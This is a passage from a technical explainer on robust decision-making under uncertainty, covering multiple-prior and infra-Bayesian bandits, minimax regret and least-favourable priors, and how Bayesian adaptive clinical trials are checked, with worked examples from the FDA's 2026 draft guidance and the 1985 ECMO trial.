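after *t* months. With their monthly standard deviation σ of 5.5% and α = 0.1, that is 3.4 percentage points either way after one year and 1.1 after ten. As the range narrows, she tends to put more into shares. A Bayesian with the same logarithmic utility would invest the same fraction for a given past average, however many months it covered.

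The investor sees market returns whether or not she owns shares, so her caution doesn't stop her from learning. In the one-try example, caution does stop the agent from learning, because an agent that never tries the arm has no data with which to reject its most pessimistic prior. The test therefore keeps the whole range from 0.05 to 0.30.

### Bandits with several priors

*The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) showed that a version of the Gittins index remains optimal for agents that use maxmin. Uncertainty about which prior is right for an arm, which economists call ambiguity, makes the agent less willing to experiment with that arm and more willing to experiment with the others.

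In the one-try example, the unknown arm's index is 0.68 for a Bayesian with *p* = 0.175, but only 0.34 for a maxmin agent with the range 0.05 to 0.30. Since the known arm pays 0.5, only the Bayesian tries the unknown one. Anderson (2012) likewise found that ambiguity-averse agents have Gittins indexes below the optimal level and so appear to undervalue experiments. But if the maxmin agent is also unsure about the "known" arm and thinks it pays a constant amount between 0.3 and 0.7, it values that arm at the worst case, 0.3, and tries the unknown arm first. Its willingness to explore therefore depends on how its ambiguity is spread among the arms.

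An agent can use multiple priors without being pessimistic. Finan and Pouzo (2022), in *Reinforcing RCTs with Multiple Priors while Learning about External Validity*, consider a policymaker who is testing a programme and has several sources of prior information, such as earlier trials elsewhere and expert opinion. She turns each source into a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. She then averages the posteriors, weighting each source by how well it predicted the results so far.

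For example, suppose an agent has two priors for a new treatment's recovery rate, Beta(10, 20) from one source and Beta(20, 10) from another, and gives them equal weight. After 7 of 10 patients recover, the posterior means are 0.425 and 0.675. The results were 8.2 times as probable under the second prior, so its weight rises to 89% and the combined estimate is 0.65. If 70 of 100 patients had recovered instead, its weight would be 99.8%.

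A Bayesian who starts with equal weight on each source and updates those weights by Bayes' rule arrives at exactly the same weights for each treatment as this method does. The method is therefore ordinary Bayesian learning with a mixture prior, and a good way to construct such a prior, although Finan and Pouzo contrast it with a Bayesian who fixes the weights in advance.

A source that excludes the truth loses its weight if another source includes the truth and the policymaker keeps giving the treatment to at least some minimum share of people. A policymaker who maximises her own expected payoff may let the share fall below that minimum, so Finan and Pouzo study rules that force some experimentation. In a test with data from a charitable fundraising experiment, the policymaker with several priors could stop in a third of the time a standard randomised trial took, without a significant increase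 in wrong conclusions.

### Hypotheses that predict only a range

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), each hypothesis assigns every arm a set of possible outcome distributions, whereas the agents described so far have a set of priors over environments. The outcome in each round can come from any distribution in the chosen arm's set, and which distribution it comes from can depend on what happened in earlier rounds. This approach is part of a research programme called infra-Bayesianism.

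This makes it much easier to include a true hypothesis. Suppose a microbe's resistance changes, making the new treatment's success rate move between 60% and 70%. Every Beta prior rules out such changes. But the hypothesis "the new treatment always works for at least 60% of patients" is true, and the agent can learn to rely on it without modelling the microbe.

The standard of success changes too. For a hypothesis *M*, let *M(a)* be its set of distributions for action *a*. Over *T* rounds, the regret is

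T · maxₐ min over μ in M(a) of E_μ[reward] − (expected total reward)

in the worst environment consistent with *M*. The first term is what the agent could guarantee itself if it knew only that *M* was true. An agent with low regret for every hypothesis earns, on average, nearly as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or more.

Such an agent is pessimistic only within each hypothesis, so it can't ignore a favourable hypothesis just because an unfavourable one is also possible. In the one-try example over *T* undiscounted rounds, never trying the arm has a regret of 0.5*T* if the arm is good, while trying it once adds at most 0.5 to the regret if the arm is bad. An agent whose regret grows more slowly than *T* must therefore try the arm.

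The guarantee is only as strong as the true hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose the new treatment's success rate varies between 50% and 90% and averages 70%, but the doctor considers only the hypotheses "at least 60%" and "at least 40%". Only the second is true, and it guarantees less than the old treatment's 55%. A doctor who always uses the old treatment has no regret by this measure, but loses an average of 0.15 recoveries per patient compared with always using the new one.

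*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended the theory to more general problems. Its algorithm estimates outcomes with a kind of prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are inconsistent with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth can't grow. No bettor can profit for long, so the predictions can't stay far from a true hypothesis. For a finite number of hypotheses, the bound on the total error is close to the one for Bayesian updating.

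The market also needs a pessimistic trader, who profits when predicted rewards are too high. If an arm's reward is 0.8 and a true hypothesis implies only that it is at least 0.7, a prediction of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too optimistic. The algorithm chooses actions at random, using the market's predictions to set probabilities that balance keeping regret low against gaining information that would distinguish between the hypotheses.

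For bandits in which the hypotheses form a space of *Z* dimensions, Appel and Kosoy prove that regret grows roughly as *Z*√*T*. Kosoy had earlier obtained *Z*²√*T*, so with ten dimensions the new bound is ten times smaller, apart from constants and logarithms. They also study tasks with several states that restart after *H* steps. With *S* states, *A* actions and *T* episodes, regret is at most of order

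H · √(S³AT)

apart from logarithms, if the reward that the agent can guarantee itself in an episode is at most 1. For ten steps, five states and two actions, this is about 158√*T*, which becomes informative only after 25,000 episodes. Because every episode starts afresh, the result doesn't cover permanent traps.

A stricter standard would compare the agent with the best policy in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy cite an earlier result that, for some problems of this kind, regret measured this way grows exponentially with episode length. Their weaker standard avoids this, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm can also achieve regret that grows only as √*T*.

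## Can the prior be chosen to guard against the worst environment?

Minimax regret over a set of priors protects an agent only if the designer chose the set well. A designer who trusts no such set can instead prepare the agent for whichever of all possible priors would give it the most regret.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed this idea in the 1940s as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary opponent picks a prior, without either seeing the other's choice. The opponent tries to maximise the agent's Bayesian regret. Each prior has a minimum Bayesian regret that any policy can achieve, and the least favourable prior is the one with the highest minimum.

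In the one-try example with a discount factor of 0.9, if the arm is good with probability *p*, the expected regrets are

never try: 5p  try: 0.5(1 − p)

The agent's best reply gives the smaller of the two regrets, so the opponent does best at *p* = 1/11, where both equal 5/11, or about 0.455.

If the agent tries the arm with probability *q* and otherwise never tries it, its regret is 5(1 − *q*) if the arm is good and 0.5*q* if it is bad. Both equal 5/11 when *q* = 10/11, the same mixture that minimax regret gave for the range 0.05 to 0.30. The agent can therefore limit its regret to 5/11 whichever kind of arm it faces, and the opponent can force its regret to be at least that high.

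### Why the right prior is not enough

The table compares four policies for this problem.

| Policy | Regret, arm is good | Regret, arm is bad | Average at p = 1/11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never try | 5 | 0 | 0.455 |
| Try at once | 0 | 0.5 | 0.455 |
| Thompson sampling with prior 1/11 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| Try with probability 10/11 | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.455 |

All four policies are Bayes-optimal under the least favourable prior, because that prior makes the agent indifferent between trying the arm and not trying it. But only the last has the lowest possible worst-case regret. An ordinary Bayesian agent given the prior 1/11 may therefore never try the arm and lose 5.

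*Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) points out that the same thing happens in larger problems. If the agent has finitely many policies to choose from, at least two of them are best replies to the worst prior, and the safe policy is a particular mixture of these.

Thompson sampling does better when the agent doesn't need to explore. *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) cites a 2016 result for a discounted problem with three options, in which the agent sees what every option would have earned. In that problem, the agent's exact equilibrium strategy is a form of Thompson sampling.

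The difficulty disappears if every prior has only one best reply. Xu and Zeevi (2023), in *Bayesian Design Principles for Frequentist Sequential Learning*, prove that the reply to the least favourable prior is then safe, provided the agent's objective is strongly convex in the agent's choice (it curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount). Adding a small penalty to the agent's regret can supply this curvature. With a penalty of 0.1(*q* − 0.5)², the opponent's best choice moves from *p* = 0.091 to *p* = 0.106, and the agent's only best reply is *q* = 10/11.

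In symmetric problems the agent may not need to randomise. *Policy Learning with Weak Signals* (2026) studies decisions based on noisy estimates. Suppose a doctor has one estimate of a treatment's effect, with a standard error of 1, and adopts the treatment if the estimate is positive. If the true effect has size *t*, the doctor makes the wrong choice with probability Φ(−*t*), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and then loses *t*. The expected loss *t*Φ(−*t*) peaks at 0.17 when *t* ≈ 0.75, because mistakes matter less when the effect is smaller and are less likely when it is larger.

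The least favourable prior gives equal weight to effects of +0.75 and −0.75. The doctor's rule is Bayes-optimal under this prior, so every other rule loses at least 0.17 on average, and therefore loses at least 0.17 in one of the two cases. The doctor's rule never loses more than 0.17, so no rule has a lower worst-case loss.

### The minimax theorem

The minimax theorem for regret generalises the equality in the one-try example:

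min over policies of (highest regret in any environment) = max over priors of (lowest Bayesian regret of any policy)

The right side cannot exceed the left, because a policy's average regret is at most its highest regret. The two sides are equal only under certain conditions.

Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, prove the equality for bandits and for related problems in which the agent may not see its own reward. The opponent fixes the outcomes of all rounds in advance, and regret is measured against the best single action in hindsight. The agent may randomise, knows the horizon and has finitely many actions. The theorem needs no assumption about the outcomes or the agent's signals. The maximum is taken only over priors on finitely many outcome sequences, and the opponent may be able to approach it without reaching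 it.

In their proof, Lattimore and Szepesvári treat a randomised policy as a random choice among deterministic policies, made before the first round. Expected regret is then linear in both the probabilities of these policies and the prior. They show that the space of probability distributions over deterministic policies is compact, so they can exchange the minimum and the maximum using Sion's minimax theorem.

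This result lets a theorist bound worst-case regret by bounding Bayesian regret for every prior. For *k* arms and *n* rounds, Lattimore and Szepesvári obtain a bound of √(2*kn*), half the best earlier one. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 200. A lower bound cited by Bubeck and Liu shows that the order √(*kn*) can't be improved. The proof shows that a policy with this guarantee exists but doesn't construct one.

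Such proofs often combine two quantities, the agent's uncertainty about the best policy and the squared regret it incurs per unit of information. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why one shouldn't take the worst value of each separately. Under one prior in its example, the same action is best in every state of a middle stage. The agent has little to learn, but its squared regret per unit of information is high because each failed episode rules out at most one action. Under another prior, the best action in each state is independent of the others, so the agent has much more to learn but incurs less squared regret per unit of information. The product of the two quantities is of the same order under both priors. Multiplying their worst values, which come from different priors, gives a larger figure that neither prior produces.

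Kleine Buening and colleagues prove the equality for Markov decision processes when there are finitely many environments, states and actions, the reward function is known and the horizon is fixed. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, extend it to continuous states and actions. They assume that the set of possible environments is compact and that regret is bounded and changes continuously with the environment.

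The equality also depends on comparing the agent with someone who knows the environment. If the comparison is with someone who knows only the prior, the opponent can't force any regret on an agent that also knows the prior. An agent that doesn't know the prior still can't guarantee a regret below 5/11 in the one-try example.

### Computing a worst-case prior

*Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret* (Androulakis and Dimitrakakis, 2014) is an early work on finding worst-case priors for Markov decision processes. Kleine Buening and colleagues later developed two methods for finding them.

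Their cutting-plane method repeatedly tests a prior near the centre of those that remain. In the one-try example it would start at *p* = 0.5, where trying the arm is Bayes-optimal. The regret of trying, 0.5(1 − *p*), is lower for every larger *p*, so the worst prior can't be above 0.5 and the method discards the priors that are. Tests at 0.25 and then 0.125 discard the priors above those values for the same reason. At 0.0625, never trying is optimal and its regret, 5*p*, is lower for every smaller *p*, so the method discards the priors below 0.0625. After these four tests, the worst prior must be between 0.0625 and 0.125.

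With more environments, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume with high probability. But each test requires computing a Bayes-optimal policy, so the method is practical only for short horizons.

The other method alternates small changes to the policy and the prior. It samples environments from the current prior, adjusts the policy to lower its regret in them, then moves prior weight towards environments where the policy still has high regret. The method provably reaches a point where small changes make little further difference if there are finitely many environments and the policy has a separate setting for each history, but no such guarantee exists for Dirichlet priors. The guarantee's bound on the number of steps contains a term proportional to *T*¹⁰, where *T* is the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies that term by about 1,000.

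Kleine Buening and colleagues tested these ideas on three kinds of problem:

- **Bandits with rewards of 0 or 1.** For two arms and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst independent Beta prior was about Beta(0.8, 0.8) for each arm. This is close to uniform, with slightly more weight near 0 and 1. The parameters rose with the number of arms and the discount factor. Regret was generally high when the prior made the arms hard to tell apart.
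- **Small sets of environments.** In five sets of 16 randomly generated Markov decision processes, the minimax policy had significantly lower worst-case regret than the best policy for a uniform prior. This is what one would expect, since the minimax policy minimises exactly that quantity.
- **Infinitely many environments.** With five states, two actions and 1,000 steps, they searched for a worst Dirichlet prior and a matching policy, then evaluated policies under six priors. These included the uniform prior, a prior over deterministic environments and one that put all its weight on a known chain problem. The approximate minimax policy was the most robust across the six.

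The last test is the most informative because some of its priors weren't used in training. But the search could find only an approximate solution, so the result doesn't guarantee good performance under other priors. Kleine Buening and colleagues left open whether the minimax theorem holds when the opponent must choose a Dirichlet prior. The theorem by Bongole and colleagues doesn't resolve this, because it applies when the opponent can choose any prior, and a mixture of two Dirichlet priors is usually not a Dirichlet prior.

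### A new belief every round

Xu and Zeevi avoid computing one worst prior for the whole horizon. Their agent stores only a distribution *q* over which action is best, which starts out uniform. In each round it calculates a new belief about the environment and the best action, which they call an "algorithmic belief". It chooses the belief that maximises

expected regret − (1/η) · (expected information gain + distance from q)

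Here η is a learning rate, information gain measures how much the next observation should reveal about the best action, and the distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Under the chosen belief, the agent has high regret and little to learn, but the belief can't be too far from *q*.

In the simpler of their two main algorithms, the agent then draws an action from *q*, observes the result and updates the new belief with Bayes' rule. The posterior over which action is best becomes the next *q*, and the agent discards everything else.

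With *K* actions, regret over *T* rounds is at most log(*K*)/η plus the expected sum of the maximised scores. The proof uses the weight that *q* gives to the action that is best in hindsight. This weight starts at 1/*K* and can't exceed 1, so its logarithm can rise by at most log *K* in total. Because the agent chose each belief as a worst case, its expected regret in a round is at most that round's maximised score plus 1/η times the expected rise in the logarithm. Adding up the rounds gives the bound.

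For rewards of 0 or 1, a simplified version has regret of at most 2√(2(*K* + 2)*T* log *K*), even if an opponent chooses the rewards. With two arms and 10,000 rounds, this is about 471. Lattimore and Szepesvári's bound is lower, at 200, but this one comes with an algorithm that can be run. With η = 0.1, a success raises an action's probability from 0.50 to 0.525, and a failure lowers it to 0.475. A probability of 0.10 rises to 0.15 or falls to 0.06, so each result counts for more when the agent rarely chooses the action.

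Xu and Zeevi compared this version with other algorithms in simulated bandits:

| Problem | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 16 arms with fixed success rates | Similar to Thompson sampling, better than an optimistic algorithm |
| 16 arms with rewards taken from lines of a Jackson Pollock painting | Better than EXP3, the usual algorithm for rewards chosen by an opponent |
| 16 arms whose success rates change three times | Similar to Thompson sampling that restarts at each change |
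| Four arms whose success rates rise and fall in waves | Best of those tested, while Thompson sampling reacted slowly |

In the third problem, the restarting algorithm, unlike the new one, knew in advance when the changes would occur. The new algorithm adapts quickly partly because it keeps so little past information. But the designer still has to choose η, whose best value differed between problems, and all the experiments also included a small amount of forced random exploration.

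Xu and Zeevi's other main algorithm also optimises the action probabilities against the worst belief. They describe a variant for fixed environments that keeps beliefs about whole models, which suits reinforcement learning with several states. *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* (2025) generalises both kinds of belief, for example to problems where the transition probabilities are fixed and an opponent chooses the rewards. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) gives simpler statements and alternative proofs of several of the regret identities.

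### Reward or regret, and in which environments?

If the opponent minimised reward instead of maximising regret, it would set *p* to 0 in the one-try example, and the agent, like the maxmin agent, would never try the arm. Kleine Buening and colleagues use regret because an unrestricted opponent that minimised reward could choose environments in which every reward is zero, making all policies equally good.

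Maximizing worst-case reward makes more sense when the designer can limit the possible environments. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) studies an agent that must cooperate with unknown partners from a given population. The policy with the best worst-case reward is guaranteed at least as much expected reward with any mix of those partners as it gets under the worst prior over them.

The choice of environments also affects regret. Suppose the doctor has two patients left and the new treatment's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The least favourable prior then assigns a 38% probability to the treatment always working and 62% to it never working. The doctor's best policy is to try the new treatment with probability 62%, which limits regret to 0.341 recoveries. If the doctor knows that the rate is between 0.3 and 0.7, the limit falls to 0.168.

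Under this prior, a treatment either always works or never works, which few doctors would believe. The prior excludes a true success rate of 0.7, but the policy's regret at that rate is only 0.14. The guarantee holds because the doctor checked the policy against every possible rate, so the prior doesn't need to give the true rate positive probability.

Adding a single environment can change the policy a lot. Suppose the designer of the one-try agent also allows for an environment where trying the unknown arm destroys the known one. Trying the unknown arm can now lose 5 instead of 0.5, so the safest policy tries it with probability 1/2 instead of 10/11, and worst-case regret rises from 0.455 to 2.5.

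The guarantee is almost useless for very broad classes of environments. Suppose there are ten doors, the agent can't come back through any of them, and only one leads to a reward of 1 on each of *H* steps. If the opponent picks the good door at random, every policy has an average regret of 0.9*H*. The class of all computable environments includes these ten, so no agent can guarantee a lower regret across that class.

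Guarding against the worst case also means ignoring useful knowledge about which success rates are likely. If the success rates of new treatments are really drawn from Beta(1, 2), the policy that is minimax over all success rates has an average regret of 0.206, more than three times the 0.061 of a doctor who gives both patients the old treatment.

The designer can compromise by allowing only priors close to the one they believe. Hodges and Lehmann also proposed, in 1952, following one's own prior but limiting the worst-case loss. The doctor who believes in Beta(1, 2) risks a regret of 0.9 by never trying the new treatment. Trying it with probability 22% lowers the worst-case regret to 0.7 but raises average regret from 0.061 to 0.113.

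## How are priors checked in Bayesian adaptive clinical trials?

A company testing a new drug usually expects it to work, and a regulator has reason to doubt that expectation. If the company builds its expectation into the prior, the regulator will ask how often the trial would reach the wrong conclusion when that prior is mistaken. To answer, statisticians assume a particular true effect and find how often the trial would reach right and wrong conclusions, either by direct calculation or by simulating many trials. These frequencies are the trial's operating characteristics. They are usually computed for one assumed effect at a time, just as fixed-environment regret is computed for one environment at a time.

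The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) describes how the agency wants companies to make these checks.

### A success rule and its error rates

Suppose 100 patients each try a new drug and a placebo, and the trial records the difference in each patient's health score. The differences have a standard deviation of 1, and *d* is the true average difference. A typical Bayesian trial succeeds if

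P(d > 0 | data) > 0.975

The type I error is the probability of success when the drug has no effect. Power is the probability of success when the drug has a specified real effect. By convention, the type I error is at most 2.5% and power is 80% or 90%.

The average of 100 differences has a standard error of 0.1. Under a flat prior, the trial succeeds if the observed average is above 0.196, or 1.96 standard errors above zero. If *d* is 0, this happens in 2.5% of trials.

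Now suppose the company uses a normal prior centred on 0.2 and worth 25 patients, so that its standard deviation is 1/√25 = 0.2. The posterior mean is

(25 × 0.2 + 100 × observed average) / 125

and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√125 = 0.089. Success requires a posterior mean above 1.96 × 0.089 = 0.175, so an observed average of 0.169 is now enough. The table compares this prior with two others.

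| Prior | Average needed for success | Type I error | Power if d = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 0.196 | 2.5% | 85% |
| Centred on 0.2, worth 25 patients | 0.169 | 4.5% | 90% |
| Centred on 0, worth 25 patients | 0.219 | 1.4% | 79% |

The optimistic prior adds five percentage points of power but nearly doubles the type I error.

### Can a prior add power without adding false successes?

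If the regulator requires a type I error of 2.5%, the company can keep its optimistic prior and raise the threshold from 0.975 to 0.986. An observed average of 0.196 gives a posterior probability of 0.986, so the trial now succeeds in the same cases as under the flat prior, and its power returns to 85%.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues showed in 2020 that this is true of many trials. The earlier results are fixed when the new trial starts, so any decision rule only divides the possible new results into successes and failures. In a trial like this one, a simple cut-off on the average has the highest power against every positive effect among all rules with the same type I error. When such a rule exists, using outside information cannot increase power while keeping the type I error at 2.5%.

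One objection to strict control is that it makes the regulator ignore real evidence. Suppose the prior comes from a sound earlier trial in which 25 similar patients averaged 0.2, and the 100 new patients average 0.18. Together, the 125 patients average 0.184, and the posterior probability of benefit is 0.980. The new patients alone give 0.964, so the trial fails under strict control. If all 125 patients had been in one trial, the analysis would have included them all.

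The 4.5% figure also assumes that the earlier trial came out well. For a drug with no effect, 25 patients average 0.2 or more only 16% of the time. If the company pools the two trials whatever the first one shows, the overall probability of a false success is 2.5%. But if it uses the earlier trial only when that trial's average is above zero, the probability rises to about 3.4%. The reply is therefore much stronger if the company committed to using the earlier data before seeing them.

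A regulator may care more about a different error rate, the share of successful trials in which the drug doesn't work. As the FDA points out, this is what a false positive means in a Bayesian analysis. This rate depends on how many of the drugs that companies test are effective. In the next table, effective drugs have *d* = 0.3 and the others have no effect.

| Prior used in the analysis | False successes, if half of drugs work | False successes, if one in ten works |
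| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 2.9% | 21% |
| Centred on 0.2 | 4.8% | 31% |
| Centred on 0 | 1.8% | 14% |

If true effects followed the prior centred on 0.2, only about 0.3% of successes in trials analysed with that prior would be false. A company that quotes this figure assumes that its prior is right. The guidance therefore distinguishes the analysis prior, used to analyse the trial, from design priors, used to generate the true effects in simulations. Each column of the table uses a different design prior.

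Frank Harrell, a biostatistician who advised the FDA on the guidance, objects to tying Bayesian decisions to type I error at all. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, Ji (2026) reports Harrell's argument that decision-makers need the probability that the drug works given the data, and that mixing Bayesian and frequentist methods causes confusion. Ji adds that the exact effect of calibrating a Bayesian rule to type I error is unclear and may need more research.

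### Limiting what the prior can do

To counter the company's optimism, a designer can choose a sceptical prior, such as the one centred on 0 above, which gives little weight to large benefits. The FDA suggests this kind of prior for a drug when closely related drugs have failed in several trials, though it notes that this hasn't been standard practice. An enthusiastic prior favours benefit and can keep a trial from being stopped too soon after poor early results. If the results are convincing evidence of benefit even under a sceptical prior, the choice of prior matters little.

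When the company borrows earlier data, it usually has to discount them. Suppose an earlier trial of 100 patients averaged 0.3. At full weight, its data alone give a probability of benefit of 0.9987, so the new trial would meet its success criterion before enrolling anyone. The FDA warns of the same problem in trials with children, where undiscounted results from adults would often meet the usual criteria by themselves.

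A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a fixed power between 0 and 1. This is the tempering described earlier, applied only to the old data. With a power of 0.25, the 100 earlier patients count as 25. The designer has to choose the power in advance, and it stays the same even if the new results are very different from the old ones.

Schmidli and colleagues developed the robust mixture prior in 2014 for historical control groups. It combines an informative prior based on the old data with a vague one, and Bayes' rule shifts weight towards whichever predicted the new data better. Suppose each starts with a weight of one half, and the vague prior is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the new patients average 0.3, as the old ones did, the weight of the informative prior rises to 88%. If they average −0.2, it falls to about 1%.

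The table compares these options. The last column gives the posterior mean when the new patients average −0.2.

| Use of the earlier trial | Type I error | Power if d = 0.3 | Estimate if new average is −0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full weight | 59% | 99.9% | 0.05 |
| Power prior, 0.5 | 18% | 98% | −0.03 |
| Power prior, 0.25 | 7.5% | 94% | −0.10 |
| Robust mixture | 10% | 96% | −0.19 |
| Ignored | 2.5% | 85% | −0.20 |

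The mixture's advantage is in the last column, where it almost ignores an earlier trial that the new data contradict. The FDA likewise says that many designers prefer such adaptive methods because their estimation errors are smaller when the prior and the data conflict. The mixture has no special advantage in the first two columns. Each of these rules amounts to a cut-off on the new average, so a lower type I error always comes with lower power.

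The vague part also needs care, because making it vaguer weakens the protection it is meant to provide. If its standard deviation is 10 instead of 1, it is spread so thinly that it assigns a low probability to almost every plausible result. With new patients averaging 0, the informative part then keeps 88% of the weight instead of 43%.

Statisticians can also test directly whether the prior and data conflict. Before the trial, they use the prior to calculate how likely different results are. If the earlier trial gets full weight, the predicted average for 100 new patients has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.141. An average of 0 would be 2.1 standard deviations from that mean, and a result at least that far from it has a probability of 3.4%. Evans and Moshonov, whose 2006 work the guidance cites, developed checks of this kind.

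But such a check rarely catches a false success. A useless drug succeeds when its patients happen to do well, so their results look like those the optimistic prior predicted. With the power of 0.25, for example, a new average just above the cut-off of 0.144 is only 0.7 standard deviations below what the prior predicts.

The FDA advises against using type I error to measure how much a trial borrows, partly because type I error is calculated by assuming the treatment has no benefit, which contradicts a prior that assumes one. The FDA also argues that adaptive methods borrow less when the observed effect is close to zero, which limits the rise in type I error. The mixture does reduce type I error from 59% to 10%, but 10% is still four times the usual level.

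The FDA prefers measures such as the effective sample size, which is the number of patients whose data would provide as much information as the prior. For the doctor's Beta(10, 20) prior, this is 30. For a mixture prior, it depends on the trial's results, so the company should report it across the whole range of plausible outcomes and calculate it again after the trial.

### Looking at the results early

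Adaptive trials change as data arrive, according to rules fixed in advance. The simplest change is to stop early. John Scott of the FDA told Undark, in *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), that Pfizer and BioNTech planned several checks of the data to decide whether to stop their 2020 Bayesian trial of a Covid-19 vaccine early.

Each look at the data is another chance for an ineffective drug to succeed by luck. Under a flat prior, with equally spaced looks and a threshold of 0.975 at each, the type I error rate rises with the number of looks as follows.

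| Number of looks | Type I error |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 7.1% |
| 10 | almost 10% |

With no limit on the number of looks or patients, a useless drug would eventually succeed with certainty.

The designer can bring the false-positive rate back to 2.5% by raising the threshold to about 0.992, assuming five looks, one after every 20 patients. If *d* is 0.3, power falls from 85% to about 77%, but the trial enrolls about 67 patients on average instead of 100.

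A sceptical prior can also limit the type I error, without a new threshold. The prior centred on 0 and worth 25 patients outweighs the data at the first look, when there are 20 patients. To cross the threshold at that look, the observed average has to be 2.9 standard errors above zero, compared with 2.2 at the last look. With five looks, this keeps the type I error below 3%.

A Bayesian can object that looking at the data doesn't change what the data mean. If true effects follow the prior, a posterior probability of 0.975 is correct whenever the trial stops, and at most 2.5% of successes will be false no matter how often researchers look. This argument is sound for a regulator who accepts the prior, but it doesn't support the flat prior, because no real population of drugs has effects spread evenly over all numbers.

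*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) proposes e-values as another way to monitor a trial. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the drug has no effect. In that case, the chance that a running e-value ever reaches 40 is at most 1/40, or 2.5%, so researchers can check the results after every patient.

One e-value for this trial is the probability of the data if *d* = 0.3 divided by their probability if *d* = 0. For it to reach 40 at the 100th patient, the average has to be 0.273 instead of 0.196. Even with a look after every patient, power is only about 71%, but the limit on false successes doesn't depend on a prior or on a schedule of looks.

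### Giving more patients the better treatment

Response-adaptive allocation changes the share of patients who get each treatment as results come in. In a trial based on Thompson sampling, each new patient's chance of getting a treatment equals the current probability that the treatment is best. Designers often make this allocation less uneven. For example, taking the square roots of probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25.

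Unequal groups usually make the comparison less precise. Suppose 200 patients are split between two treatments, outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, and the true difference is 0.4. In the table, the split is fixed in advance to isolate its effect on power.

| Patients on better / worse treatment | Power |
| --- | --- |
| 100 / 100 | 81% |
| 160 / 40 | 62% |
| 180 / 20 | 40% |

At an 80:20 split, the trial would need about 313 patients to get back to 81%. About 63 of them would get the worse treatment, compared with 100 in the equal trial, but patients outside the trial would wait longer for the answer. Which design is better for patients overall depends on how many people have the disease.

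Villar and colleagues found in 2015 that bandit rules such as the Gittins index give patients in the trial large benefits but can have very low statistical power. They proposed a modified rule that protects the size of the control group. In 2023 Robertson and colleagues reviewed the field and argued that the effect of response-adaptive allocation on power depends on the rule used. Some rules aim for power instead of patient benefit. For example, if two treatments work for 90% and 50% of patients, a trial estimates the difference most precisely by giving 62.5% of patients the worse one, because its results vary more.

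Adaptive allocation can also distort the estimates. Suppose a doctor tries a new treatment on one patient and uses it on a second only if the first recovers. If the treatment works for 70% of patients, the observed success rate averages 59.5%, because a failure on the first patient ends the test before a later success can raise the rate.

Changes in recovery rates during a trial can also bias the comparison. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but the recovery rate for both rises from 50% in the first 100 patients to 60% in the next 100. If the share of patients given the new treatment rises from 50% to 80%, its overall recovery rate is 56%, compared with 53% for the old one, so it wrongly appears better. The FDA mentions two cancer trials, GBM AGILE and Precision Promise, whose Bayesian models are designed to correct for such changes when they use control patients from earlier periods.

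### The 1985 ECMO trial

The best-known example of the trade-off is a University of Michigan trial that Bartlett and colleagues published in 1985. It tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, on newborns with severe respiratory failure. The researchers thought conventional treatment would not work for most of these babies, so they wanted as few as possible to receive it.

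The ECMO trial used a "play-the-winner" rule, which works like an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. A ball drawn at random decides the next baby's treatment. Each survival adds a ball for the treatment that baby received, and each death adds a ball for the other treatment. The first baby received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three balls for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. Eleven babies eventually received ECMO, and all survived. One received conventional treatment.

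The starting balls act like the imaginary patients in a prior. With five balls for each treatment instead of one, the third baby would have had a 58% chance of receiving ECMO instead of 75%, and the trial would probably have had more than one baby in the control group.

There is so little information about conventional treatment that the conclusion depends heavily on the prior for it. The table gives the posterior probability that ECMO is better, under a uniform prior for ECMO and three different priors for conventional treatment.

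| Prior for survival with conventional treatment | Prior mean | Probability that ECMO is better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(2, 8) | 20% | 0.99998 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.989 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 80% | 0.922 |

The first two priors pass the threshold of 0.975 and the third does not. Many doctors were not convinced, and other researchers ran further trials. In a trial at Harvard, all nine babies randomly assigned to ECMO survived, as did six of the ten assigned to conventional treatment. A British trial with 185 babies, published in 1996, used ordinary randomisation, and 30 of the 93 babies assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional treatment.

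The Michigan researchers were therefore right about which treatment was better. Their design spared babies in the trial from the worse treatment, but it did not produce evidence that others could accept, and more babies received that treatment in later trials.

### What the FDA asks for

The guidance mainly covers trials that use a Bayesian analysis as the primary evidence that a drug is safe and effective. It is not binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation. The success rule has the general form

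P(d > a | data) > c

where *a* is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial. The guidance describes several ways to choose *a* and *c*.

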